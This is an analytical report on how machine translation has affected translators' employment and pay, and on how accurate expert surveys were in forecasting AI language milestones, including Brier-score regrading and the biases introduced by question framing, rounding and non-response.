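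The median employee in the occupation earned $60,170 in May 2025, more than the median of $50,980 for all US workers. But the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' typical wages are now below the average for the whole economy. Both can be true if the newspaper compared translators' wages with the mean, which high earners pull above the median. Neither comparison includes freelancers.

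### Separating the effect of machines from other causes

Employment may fall for unrelated reasons after a new product appears, so economists compare places or workers that the product affected more with those it affected less. In 2025 Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. Translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Frey estimates that there were about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been, a large number for an occupation of 78,300.

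Places that use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways, such as having more immigrants who need interpreters. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect translators' jobs only by changing how much people use Google Translate. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. The estimate still depends on the instrument having no other influence on translators' jobs.

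For much of this period, machines had not yet matched professionals in any careful test. Some customers had already accepted worse work from machines, so the job losses can't show when machines reached human parity.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, studied a large online marketplace for freelancers. They matched translators with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could hardly affect, by experience, pay and ratings. They then compared each group's work in May to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with its work in January to October 2023. Relative to the designers, translators took 9.0% fewer translation jobs and earned 29.7% less from them. In a similar comparison, web developers took 6.4% more jobs.

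The earnings figure is rough. Qiao and colleagues analysed the logarithm of earnings, which is undefined for zero, and before matching, translators on the platform took no translation job in about four months out of five. The usual solution is to add 1 to every value. A translator who goes from one $100 job to none then affects the result far more than one whose income falls by a third, so the percentage is not a reliable estimate of the typical pay cut.

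Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast between translators and developers with a model in which better AI helps freelancers work faster but also lets clients do without them. At first the gain in speed outweighs the loss of clients. Beyond a level of performance they call the inflection point, each improvement harms freelancers. By their account, translation had passed that point by the time ChatGPT appeared. The model implies that an occupation can't return from harm to benefit. They saw no such return in any of the markets they studied, though their test covered only ten months.

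Other marketplace data also show falling demand. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports falls of 20% to 50% in online demand for skills such as writing and translation. The Financial Times cites a fall of almost 50% in new translation projects in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

The best-known contrary result is from a Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which links surveys to official employment records and rules out effects of chatbots on earnings or hours larger than 2% after two years. The study covers eleven occupations. The Decoder names nine of them, and translation isn't one, so the result is weak evidence about what has happened to translators.

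### From translating to correcting

Many translators still have work, but agencies now often produce a machine draft and pay a freelancer to correct it, which the industry calls post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator said that agencies handling legal, financial and academic texts had roughly halved their rates per word.

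Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, called thorough post-editing "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because he has to examine the original and the draft together. A journalist gathered these accounts for a book, so the rates may not be typical. Still, the accounts show that an employment count can miss a large loss of income.

*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a translation market splitting between poorly paid post-editing and continued demand for excellent translators. It mentions claims of a shortage of skilled subtitlers and reports, which it describes as anecdotal, of translators leaving the industry. Technology-related jobs for linguists appear healthy.

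Some clients buy machine translation without knowing it. An in-house translator interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) said that agencies had recently begun submitting recognisably AI-generated text to the company. Figures based on declared use will miss such cases.

Surveys of translators' opinions add little to this. Frey cites one from 2024 in which over 75% feared that generative AI would reduce their income, but that figure doesn't measure how many have already lost income.

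### A forecast from editing time

Translated, a company that sells human and machine translation, has used post-editing records to forecast when machines will match the best professionals. Its *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* explains the measure it uses, Time to Edit. Software records how many seconds a professional takes to check and correct a machine's draft of a segment, and the company divides that by the number of words. By 2022 the company had records of over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers.

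The average time to edit machine translations at Translated fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds by January 2023, according to The Next Web (2023). The company's target is one second, the time that top professionals take to check a colleague's translation when it needs no changes. Editing time had fallen at a nearly constant rate of about 0.2 seconds a year, so it would take another five years to reach the target. Translated said "about six years" in a press release about its 2022 findings. Both estimates give a date of roughly 2028.

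The straight line reaches zero around 2033, but checking a translation always takes some time, so the decline must slow down before then. The forecast assumes that it won't slow down until editing time reaches one second. If editing time instead fell by a constant percentage each year, which fits the two published figures equally well, it would reach one second around 2032. The company's full data look more like a line, which the company attributes to exponential growth in computing power, data and the efficiency of algorithms. The forecast therefore also depends on that growth continuing.

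A more basic problem is that Translated leaves out every sentence the translator didn't change, even though its target is the time needed to check a translation that requires no changes. As machines improve, more of their good sentences drop out of the sample, leaving only those that translators edited. The average could therefore stay above one second even after machines had matched professionals.

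The company also excludes work for large customers, sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, and all languages except English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The date therefore doesn't apply to languages such as Icelandic, where machines were still well behind in 2025.

Editing time can also fall because translators hurry. The Financial Times's interviewees said that lower rates per word force them to work faster. Translated thinks changes in its translators' work had a negligible effect on editing time, because the number of errors in finished translations hadn't changed significantly. But Translated has a commercial interest in the result, because falling editing times help promote its own engine, ModernMT, which almost all its translators chose after 2018.

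The company's error counts make parity with human translators look further away. Raw machine output had about 50 errors per 1,000 words, compared with 10 after one professional reviewed it and 5 after a second did. The company also expected requests for professional translation to grow at least tenfold "soon". Employment of translators in the United States has fallen since 2023, but requests may still have grown, because agencies could be handling more of them with fewer people.

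### Captions

In 2021 the median respondent to the survey of speech researchers expected television captioning to be "automatic and pervasive" by 2025. Captions are pervasive on American television, but largely because the law requires them. *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026), an order from the US communications regulator, the FCC, restates the rule that all new English and Spanish programmes must have captions unless exempt. In Britain, streaming services had no such duty until recently, but Ofcom's *Television and on-demand programme services* says the largest will now have to meet quotas.

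Captioning is less clearly automatic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still lists simultaneous captioners, who transcribe live television, as an occupation. 4rfv describes a method that British broadcasters have used for live programmes, in which a person listens and repeats the words to speech recognition software tuned to that person's voice. The software then doesn't have to transcribe several guests talking at once.

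Some American stations used speech recognition alone to caption local news. TV Technology's *FCC Debates Evolution of Live Captioning for News* quotes the head of a deaf advocacy group, who said that some deaf viewers were "furious" about the results. The FCC (2014) adopted "non-quantitative" quality standards, so a station can't show that its captions comply just by quoting a word error rate.

### Parliaments and courts

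The same respondents expected automatic transcription of public proceedings by 2030, and some parliaments already have it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *AI transcription in parliaments* reports that Chile's Chamber of Deputies uses Whisper to transcribe sessions as they happen and publishes the transcripts the same day. In the workflow the union describes elsewhere, an editor still checks the draft against the recording.

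Accuracy is only one requirement for a transcription system. In *AI for Parliamentary Transcriptions*, Frappier and Evraire (2026) list the criteria for Canada's House of Commons. Among other things, the system must handle English and French without relying on the interpreters' audio, and it must run on the House's own computers to protect closed meetings. A very accurate commercial service could fail to meet the criteria simply because it can't run on those computers.

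Courts have been more cautious. Solicitor News' *AI-Generated Transcripts Piloted in Criminal Proceedings as Government Acknowledges Error Risks* reported in April 2026 that the British government was testing automatic transcripts and accepted that it needed safeguards to find and correct errors. In the United States, court reporters still produce word-for-word records of trials. The forecast for 2030 could come true in many parliaments but not in most criminal courts.

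### Live translation on phones

In 2021 speech researchers gave a median forecast of 2034 for translating telephones, although Skype Translator already fit the literal wording for some languages. Samsung added live translation of phone calls to its Galaxy S24 in January 2024, and Apple and Google released similar features in 2025.

Another statement in the same survey is that most multilingual people communicate with each other through speech translation on their mobile devices. Moore and Marxer report that the median predicted date for this moved from 2060 in the 2009 survey to 2037 in the 2021 survey, while "never" answers fell from 40% to 5%. The statement is about people's habits, and it may stay false however good speech translation becomes, because people who speak several languages often share one.

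### Why use trails capability or runs ahead of it

Finding rare errors takes time, which is one reason for delay. Suppose a day in court produces 40,000 words and a machine gets 1% of them wrong. Most of the 400 errors will be harmless, but one might turn "I did" into "I didn't", and somebody has to check the whole transcript against the recording to find it. If checking takes nearly as long as transcribing, the machine saves little time. Human transcribers make mistakes too, but the court knows whom to hold responsible.

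Rules can delay adoption even when a system is good enough. Most American states require court interpreters to be certified, so a system that outperformed every certified interpreter would still need the state's permission to replace one. FCC rules hold broadcasters and programme makers responsible for caption quality whichever method they choose, so they bear the risk of using a bad system.

People may also prefer to keep working the way they already do. In 2021 the median speech researcher didn't expect people to create most text by speaking until 2050, 20 years after machines were expected to match the average transcriber.

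Price and speed have the opposite effect, leading people to use machine translation even when it is worse than a human's. Most people who accept a clumsy free translation would never have hired a translator for the same text. Businesses also accept lower quality when the saving is large enough, and the Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping human post-editing because they are increasingly satisfied with machine translation alone. Their satisfaction is weak evidence of quality, because a client who can't read the original may not notice a fluent mistranslation.

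## How accurate the forecasts have been

Two people graded the 2016 ESPAI forecasts in the first half of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Both used respondents' median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing, which put amateur-level translation in 2023 and transcription in 2026. The pooled date for both milestones is 2024. The graders also had to judge which milestones machines had reached, usually without a test that matched the survey's wording.

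### Levermore's Brier score

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 tasks. He estimated that respondents had expected about 9 of them to be feasible by then. He judged that 10 were, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

He checked the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, although about 6.5 years had passed, because the survey's definition of "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to build a system. He therefore took a system that was public in February 2023 as a sign of what had been feasible a year earlier.

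Respondents' dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance rarely fell exactly on the cut-off, so Levermore rounded down to the highest probability whose date had passed. For example, the forecast for translation was a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 7. The cut-off fell between those dates, so he scored it as a 10% forecast. If the 10% date was after the cut-off, he rounded up to 10%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. If p is the forecast probability, o is 1 for a milestone that was reached and 0 for one that wasn't, and N is the number of milestones, then

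Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A 10% forecast costs only 0.01 if the milestone is not reached (0.1²) but 0.81 if it is (0.9²). A 50% forecast costs 0.25 either way. Applying this to Levermore's verdicts gives:

| Forecast after rounding | Reached | Not reached | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 tasks × 0.81 | 18 tasks × 0.01 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 3 tasks × 0.25 | 4 tasks × 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 task × 0.01 | None | 0.01 |
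| All 32 tasks | 10 tasks | 22 tasks | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, which matches his published 0.21. More than two-thirds of the 6.80 comes from the six tasks that had a 10% forecast but that he judged machines had done.

Rounding down barely affects the total, although Levermore thought it unfairly penalised the respondents. Drawing straight lines between each task's forecast points and reading off the probability at 5.5 years gives a total of 0.216. These more exact probabilities improve the score on tasks that machines had done and worsen it on tasks they hadn't, such as beating the best players at Angry Birds, and the two effects nearly cancel.

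The respondents' score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be feasible, and so gave every task a 29% chance, would have scored 0.215, which is almost as good. The respondents were about right on the overall pace of progress, but their score gives almost no evidence that they knew which tasks would come first.

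Levermore offers two comparisons as evidence of skill. In the first, he recalculated the score with every date 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner, and got 0.26 for the later dates (0.27 in the body of the post) and 0.29 for the sooner ones. Applying his stated rule to his own table gives 0.24 and 0.25, so the actual forecasts still do best, but by less than he reports.

In the second comparison, he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got 0.31. He shuffled them only once, and the result was unlucky. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one in nine shuffles would score at least as well as the real forecasts.

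The respondents' forecasts were less accurate for language tasks than for the other tasks. Scored against Levermore's verdicts, they averaged 0.34 on the eight language tasks and 0.17 on the other 24. The respondents' probabilities at 5.5 years implied that about two of the eight language tasks would be feasible, but Levermore judged that four were. His impression was that text generation and coding had progressed faster than forecast, and games and robotics more slowly.

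### Alexander's grading of two surveys

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared the year machines first reached each milestone with the year by which respondents had given it a 50% chance of happening. For the 2016 survey, he counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, and concluded that the respondents had no consistent bias. Of the milestones they had been 90% sure machines would reach by 2023, only Angry Birds had not been reached.

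The balance between early and late milestones depends on how he treated small errors. The years in his table show six milestones that came early and eight that came late or were overdue. Translation, forecast for 2023, would be a ninth if it was already overdue by June of that year. His count of six late milestones is right if he included translation and treated anything within a year of the forecast as on time. That tolerance is sensible for dates this vague, but a stricter grader could have reported that the respondents were too optimistic.

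He then graded the 2022 survey, which repeated the same questions. Nine milestones had been reached earlier than respondents expected and none had been reached late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

Some of the nine had happened before the survey. In 2019, an AI called Pluribus beat top poker professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the 2022 respondents expected machines to be good enough to win that tournament in 2027. They expected AI to write simple sorting code in Python in 2025, which Alexander dates to 2021. He considered whether these were trick questions, since people might assume that a survey about the future wouldn't include things already done. ChatGPT provided a better check because it reached its milestones after the survey closed. Alexander's judges ruled that it reached five more about three months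 later, when respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

The absence of late milestones is much weaker evidence than it seems. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so he could only have found milestones that arrived earlier than forecast. The better evidence against the 2022 respondents is that their errors were large and that some of their forecasts were for things that had already happened. The order in which they expected tasks to be achieved also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

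### The dispute over translation and transcription

Levermore judged that machines had reached the transcription milestone by February 2023 but not the translation milestone. Alexander had first planned to make the opposite judgment on both, and he told Levermore so.

On transcription, Alexander relied on Beaver's article in Interactive AI Magazine about Microsoft's 2016 claim of human parity. Beaver argues that matching people on one benchmark isn't human parity in general, and notes that Microsoft's researchers said so when presenting their paper. Alexander took the milestone to require machines to do as well as the best human transcribers. Levermore replied that the survey question was only about a typical human. OpenAI had found its Whisper model close to professional transcribers, so he thought it must be better than an ordinary listener. That inference is reasonable for clear recordings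 but less secure for the conditions the survey specified, a noisy place and varied accents. Another reader tried Whisper on a recording of that kind and thought a typical person would have done better.

Alexander ran a few quick tests of ChatGPT's translation and was satisfied. Levermore asked three friends, two of them fluent in two languages but unskilled at translation, and all three thought they translated web pages better than AI did. Levermore himself called this "questionable anecdata". His friends were close to the kind of person the survey compared AI with, but they were judging their own work.

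In the published essay, Alexander counts translation as unmet throughout. His first table lists machines as matching people at transcription in 2022, but his second lists that milestone as not yet reached. The tables also differ on making a video of a scene from a new angle. If he had used the judgments in the first table for both surveys, the 2022 respondents' forecasts would have been too late for 11 milestones instead of nine.

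These disagreements had little effect on Levermore's score. After rounding, translation and transcription both had 10% forecasts, so whichever one machines had reached costs 0.81 and the other costs 0.01. Exchanging the verdicts leaves the total at 6.80. Changing just one of them adds or removes 0.80, and 0.80 divided by 32 is 0.025. These are the possible scores:

| | Translation not reached | Translation reached |
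|---|---|---|
| **Transcription not reached** | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |
| **Transcription reached** | 0.2125 | 0.2375 |

Levermore's correction confirms the arithmetic. His first version gave a score of 0.19. After Alexander's comments, he changed his verdicts on two tasks, beating the best StarCraft players and explaining a game-playing machine's moves. The StarCraft task had a 50% forecast, so changing that verdict did not affect the score. The other task had a 10% forecast, and changing that verdict raised the score from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

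The exchange leaves the score unchanged only because of the rounding. The straight-line method gives translation about a 35% chance by 5.5 years and transcription only 14%, so respondents had expected translation first. Alexander's original verdicts would have improved their score from 0.216 to 0.203.

Nobody could have settled either question properly in early 2023, because the most relevant tests came later.

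### The language forecasts as of December 2026

More of the forecast dates have now passed and better tests exist, so the table regrades the language milestones using those tests. Each entry lists forecasts in survey order, which for ESPAI is 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016 and 2023 ESPAI dates are pooled, with the 2023 ranges estimated from Grace and colleagues' published results. The 2022 dates are the medians that Alexander lists.

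Each error is the number of years between the forecast date and the first year in which machines reached the required level, as measured by tests or graders. A lab that tried could have built such a system up to a year earlier, so the forecasts marked "too late" may have been off by up to a year more than shown.

| Milestone | Forecasts | Comparator | Outcome | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
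| ESPAI: translate most texts in popular languages | 2024; 2027; 2026–28 | Fluent bilingual, unskilled at translation | Reached by mid-2025, perhaps years earlier | 2016: about a year too early at most, perhaps too late. 2022: at least 2 years too late. 2023: at least 6 months too late | High that machines have done it, low on the year |
| ESPAI: transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024; 2027; 2026–28 | Typical human | Reached in English by 2024, but less certain for strong accents | 2016: about right. 2022: 3 years too late. 2023: 2 to 4 years too late | Medium |
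| ESPAI: answer searchable factoid questions | 2023; 2026–27; 2026–28 | Expert with internet access | Probably close, but no test against experts | 2016: probably a year or more too early. Later rounds: unclear | Low |
| ESPAI: answer searchable open-ended questions | 2026; 2027; 2026–28 | Expert with internet access | Reached in medicine in 2023, untested in most subjects | 3 to 5 years too late, if medicine is typical | Low |
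| ESPAI: answer questions with no definite answer | 2026; 2032; 2026–28 | None, only "good answers" | Reached in 2022 in both graders' view | 2016: 4 years too late. 2022: 10 years too late. 2023: 4 to 6 years too late | Medium |
| ESPAI: write a high-school history essay | 2026; 2025; 2026–28 | Student with high grades | Probably reached in 2023 | 2016: 3 years too late. 2022: 2 years too late. 2023: 3 to 5 years too late | Medium |
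| ESPAI: translate speech, learning from subtitled films | 2026; 2028; 2026–28 | None | No matching test | Cannot be scored | – |
| ESPAI: translate a newly discovered language | 2033; 2032; 2028–33 | Team of human experts | No matching test | Not yet due | – |
| ASRU: recognise speech as accurately as a transcriber | 2020; 2030; 2035; 2030; 2030 | Average human transcriber | Probably reached about 2022 on clear English recordings, not shown for meetings or most languages | 1997: 2 years too early. 2009: 13 years too late. Other surveys: 8 years too late | Medium for clear English, low otherwise |
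| ASRU: translate a voice as well as an interpreter | (2015) 2050; (2021) 2036 | Human interpreter | Not reached by February 2026 | Not yet due | High that it was unmet |

The 2016 ESPAI's dates for translation and transcription, its two most quoted milestones, were each within about a year of the best estimate of when machines reached them, although machines may have matched untrained bilinguals well before anyone tested it. Its dates for essays and open-ended answers were too late. The later rounds were less accurate even though respondents had more information, since every measurable error was a date that was too late.

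A reader who took the 2016 translation forecast to mean professional quality would grade it as at least two years too early.

How accurate the forecasts appear also depends on how the answers are summarized. For the history essay, the pooled date is 2026, three years too late, while the median answer, which Alexander used, is 2023, the correct year. For transcription, the median is less accurate than the pooled date. Neither method is consistently better on these tasks, and the difference between them is as large as many of the errors.

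Levermore and Alexander both counted the factoid milestone as reached by early 2023. That now looks generous, because a model with web search still scored slightly below a non-expert on SimpleQA in March 2025. The choice of questions made SimpleQA unusually hard for machines, but the result is better evidence than Levermore and Alexander had.

Among the ASRU forecasts for transcription that Moore and Marxer report, the oldest, from 1997, came closest, even though later respondents had seen the technology develop. But this ranking depends on the type of recording. If the statement also covers meetings with several people talking at once, where no test has yet shown parity with humans, the 1997 forecast was at least six years too early and the forecast of 2030 could still be right.

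The interpreter forecasts can't be scored yet. Xuedong Huang predicted more confidently that voice translation would match a human by 2020, which was at least six years too early.

### How much a few related milestones can measure

Levermore's rounding rule would make a Brier score for the language tasks alone almost meaningless. In December 2026 the survey is about 10.5 years old, which puts his cut-off at 9.5 years. Many of the middle answers were exactly 10 years, so they would still count as 10% forecasts. If machines have now done the six tasks for which the table gives an outcome, the respondents would score 0.53, far worse than answering 50% every time. Moving the cut-off from 9.5 to 10 years would improve their score to 0.21.

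Drawing straight lines between the forecast points avoids this jump and gives a score of about 0.19 for the six tasks at the 9.5-year cut-off. But the score still depends heavily on the verdict for each task. If machines cannot yet beat an expert at factoid questions, it rises to 0.31. One changed verdict can turn a good score into a poor one when there are only six tasks, whereas it rarely moves the score by more than 0.025 in a set of 32.

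The tasks are also closely related, so the 2016 respondents' errors on them are closer to one repeated error than to six separate ones. Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT reached five milestones at once. If OpenAI and its rivals had developed large language models three years later, most of the language milestones would have come later too, and the respondents would look optimistic instead of cautious.

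A standard formula shows how much information is lost when forecast errors are correlated. If n errors have an average correlation of r, their average is about as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors. Nobody has measured r for these forecasts. If it were 0.5, six milestones would be about as informative as 1.7 independent ones.

Repeating a survey doesn't add events to check the forecasts against. The three ESPAI rounds and five ASRU surveys provide many forecast dates for transcription, but machines reach each standard only once. The repeated forecasts are more useful for comparing groups of respondents, such as those in the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI rounds.

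These gradings also don't show whether any individual researcher forecasts well. In 2017 Grace and colleagues hoped that the near-term milestones would provide evidence about "the reliability of individual experts". But Levermore and Alexander both graded the middle answers, which can be accurate even when most individual answers are not. Grace and colleagues later noted that respondents often disagreed so widely that few of them could have been close to the truth. Identifying those few would require scoring each person's answers, but in 2016 each person saw only a few of the 32 tasks.

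## Known biases in the forecasts

Forecasts may have missed partly because of influences that have no bearing on when machines will succeed, such as how a question is worded or who answers it. The evidence is best for wording, because the ESPAI's organisers tested it by experiment.

### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two framings, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from the framing. The clearest difference is in the forecasts for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the pooled forecast reached 50% after 17 years among the 875 people who got fixed probabilities, and after 34 years among the 837 who got fixed years. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

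This gap already appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated, so the fitted curves did not create it. The median respondent gave a 50% chance at 20 years in one group and at 40 years in the other.

The effect on narrower tasks is less certain. Levermore checked ten tasks from the 2016 survey and disputed AI Impacts' claim that people consistently give later forecasts when asked about fixed years. Fixed years gave a later forecast for five tasks, including transcription and learning from subtitled films, the same forecast for three, and an earlier one for two, including the newly discovered language. If framing made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to two would still occur about 45% of the time, so ten tasks are too few to settle whether it does. Translation wasn't in his sample, but its forecast was three years later when people were asked about fixed years.

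Nobody has established the cause. A question that lists 10, 20 and 50 years may lead respondents to think the answer lies in that range. It also gives them no direct way to name a date less than ten years off, and most of the language forecasts fell within ten years. Someone who expects machine translation in four years can only give a high probability at ten years, and the fitted curve then determines how early the 50% date comes.

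Levermore and Alexander both graded only the fixed-probabilities answers, which left out the forecasts of half the 2016 respondents. For transcription, the omitted forecasts were later than the graded ones, so they would have been less accurate.

### Tasks against occupations

A second difference in wording had an even larger effect. Some ESPAI respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation. In 2023 the pooled dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap has been more than 60 years in all three rounds, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

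Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had first estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher would be automated, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last. Thinking about the hardest cases may have pushed their final answer later.

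All the ESPAI's language milestones are tasks, and none of the four occupations it asks about is a language job. Experts might give a far later date for when machines could replace translators than for when machines could translate as well as a professional, even if told to ignore adoption in both cases, but nobody has tested this.

Readers tend to see only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. He recommends combining the two sets of answers, which puts the 50% date at 2073.

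### Receding dates

Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Alexander suspects that something similar happens with shorter forecasts. Respondents without a detailed view may pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but not hopeless problem, and the same number will sound just as right six years later.

He tested this by comparing the median forecasts from 2016 and 2022. Every date would have moved six years later if people had predicted the same wait both times, and none would have moved if they had kept to the same dates. Across the 32 tasks, the median shift was three years later. The date for amateur-level translation moved four years later and the date for transcription one year later.

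The ASRU surveys are no more consistent with forecasters always predicting the same wait. The overall median forecast moved 18 years later in the 12 years to 2009, then only two years later in the next 12. A fixed wait would have moved it 12 years later in each period.

A forecaster who sees a milestone missed should move the date back, so a receding date isn't necessarily a bias. In 2016 the median answers for translation were a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 7 and 90% within 15. Straight lines between those points give about a 40% chance of success by 2022. Someone who held that view and saw no success by 2022 should rule out the first six years and spread the whole probability over the later ones. Half of the remaining 60% falls before year 11, so the new 50% date is 2027, the same date the 2022 respondents gave.

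The same calculation for all eight language tasks gives:

| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Date implied by the 2016 answers if machines had not succeeded by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (amateur level) | 2023 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Transcription | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Factoid questions | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2024–25 |
| Open-ended questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2028 |
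| History essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2027 |
| Speech translation from subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Newly discovered language | 2036 | 2032 | 2038 |

The 2022 dates are later than the implied dates for three tasks, earlier for three and the same for two. So if respondents were right that machines had not yet succeeded at these tasks, the language forecasts moved about as much as they should have. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats the median answers as if they came from one person. The largest unexplained delay, about four years, is for answering questions that have no definite answer. Within months of the survey, ChatGPT was handling such questions well.

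That points to a different fault from habit. The respondents may have updated sensibly from a mistaken belief about what machines could already do.

Surveying the same people again would be a better test of whether experts have changed their minds, because a forecast date can also move when different people answer. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that a fixed panel may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute has run such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025.

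The panel has already repeated one question, about how large AI's impact on society will be in 2040 on a ten-level scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are small but real changes of mind. However, because the question asks about a fixed year, the answers can't show whether forecasters keep saying that an event is the same number of years away. To test that, the panel would have to repeat a question about when something will happen.

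### Round numbers

In 2016 the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks and five years for another four. In 2022 it was five years for 16 tasks and ten years for six.

Much of the apparent movement between the two surveys comes from these round numbers. The dates for eight tasks, including transcription, moved one year later because the answer went from ten years to five. The dates for another five tasks moved exactly six years later because the answer was five years both times or ten years both times. The one-year shift for transcription is therefore poor evidence that opinion had stayed steady. Respondents may have thought in 2016 that it was about ten years away, and in 2022 that it was about five.

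Rounding affects the ESPAI and ASRU surveys differently. ESPAI respondents give a number of years, so if someone always rounds to ten, their forecast date moves later with each survey. ASRU respondents give a calendar year, and someone who always rounds to 2030 may appear to hold a firm conviction because their date doesn't change.

Forecasters also round probabilities and percentages. In a 2025 survey, the median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but the true figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI, reviewing the survey, suspected that many forecasters had just picked a round figure such as 1% or 2%. Rounding a date to the nearest five years can't produce such a large proportional error for a milestone ten years away, but it can greatly distort the forecast for one two years away.

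### Results outside a researcher's own field

The 2022 respondents gave future dates for several tasks machines had already done, such as beating top poker professionals. Because the survey assigned tasks at random, many of them were probably judging fields they didn't follow.

Respondents may also have read the milestones more strictly than the graders did. The ESPAI asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest, so comparing language researchers' forecasts for the language tasks with everyone else's could test whether specialists are better informed.

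The limited evidence doesn't suggest that specialists forecast more accurately. The speech researchers' 2015 forecast for transcription was about eight years too late for clear English recordings, while the 2016 forecast by the ESPAI's mixed group was about right. However, this is a single comparison, and the two forecasts were for different milestones.

### Region

In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. They also gave significantly earlier dates than North Americans in the two previous rounds, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

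The difference has little effect on the overall date. About 39% of those who answered the question in 2023 had studied in Asia, and people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. If the same holds for people who studied there, they made up about 46% of those contacted. Correcting for that would make the overall date less than a year earlier.

Grace and colleagues don't give regional figures for translation or transcription. Researchers who speak Chinese or Hindi may well judge machine translation differently from those who use only English, but whether that makes their forecasts earlier or later is unknown.

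### People who did not respond

Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. That is normal for such a large survey, since one analysis implies a response rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. But the results could still be misleading if the researchers who didn't take part held different views.

The organisers looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. Most of these characteristics were not significantly associated with forecasts for general human-level AI, so the imbalances probably introduced little bias.

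Enthusiasts and alarmists might also have been more eager to reply. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although they linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of publicity. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such AI would arrive, so people with a strong prior interest can't have dominated the results. Few people dropped out over particular questions, since on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

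These checks compare publicly available characteristics, so they cannot show what non-respondents thought. The ASRU surveys have no comparable check, and non-response is a more serious concern there because only 21 people responded in 2021.

### How the pooling method changes the answer

Grace and colleagues average everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median instead and got later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, which makes the pooled forecast look more certain. This was true for general human-level AI and for each of the four occupations.

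The average reaches low probabilities sooner than the median because a confident minority can raise it alone. If one person in five is sure that a milestone will arrive next year and the rest think it impossible, the average chance is 20% and the median is zero. The strength of the doubters' doubt also has little effect on the average. Averaging forecasts of 1% and 10% gives 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% only lowers that to about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% and 1.0%. Adamczewski considered that method but found it unworkable because so many of the fitted curves give probabilities of almost exactly 0% or 100%.

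For the 50% date that most people quote, the pooling method has no consistent direction. On the eight language tasks in 2016, the published pooled date was later than the middle answer for three, earlier for three and the same for two. The largest difference was 3.4 years, for the newly discovered language. (Part of these differences comes from framing, because the pooled dates include both groups and the middle answers only one.)

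### Whether experts forecast better than other people

AI researchers' 2023 forecasts for general human-level AI did not differ significantly by seniority, whether measured by number of citations or by time spent in the field.

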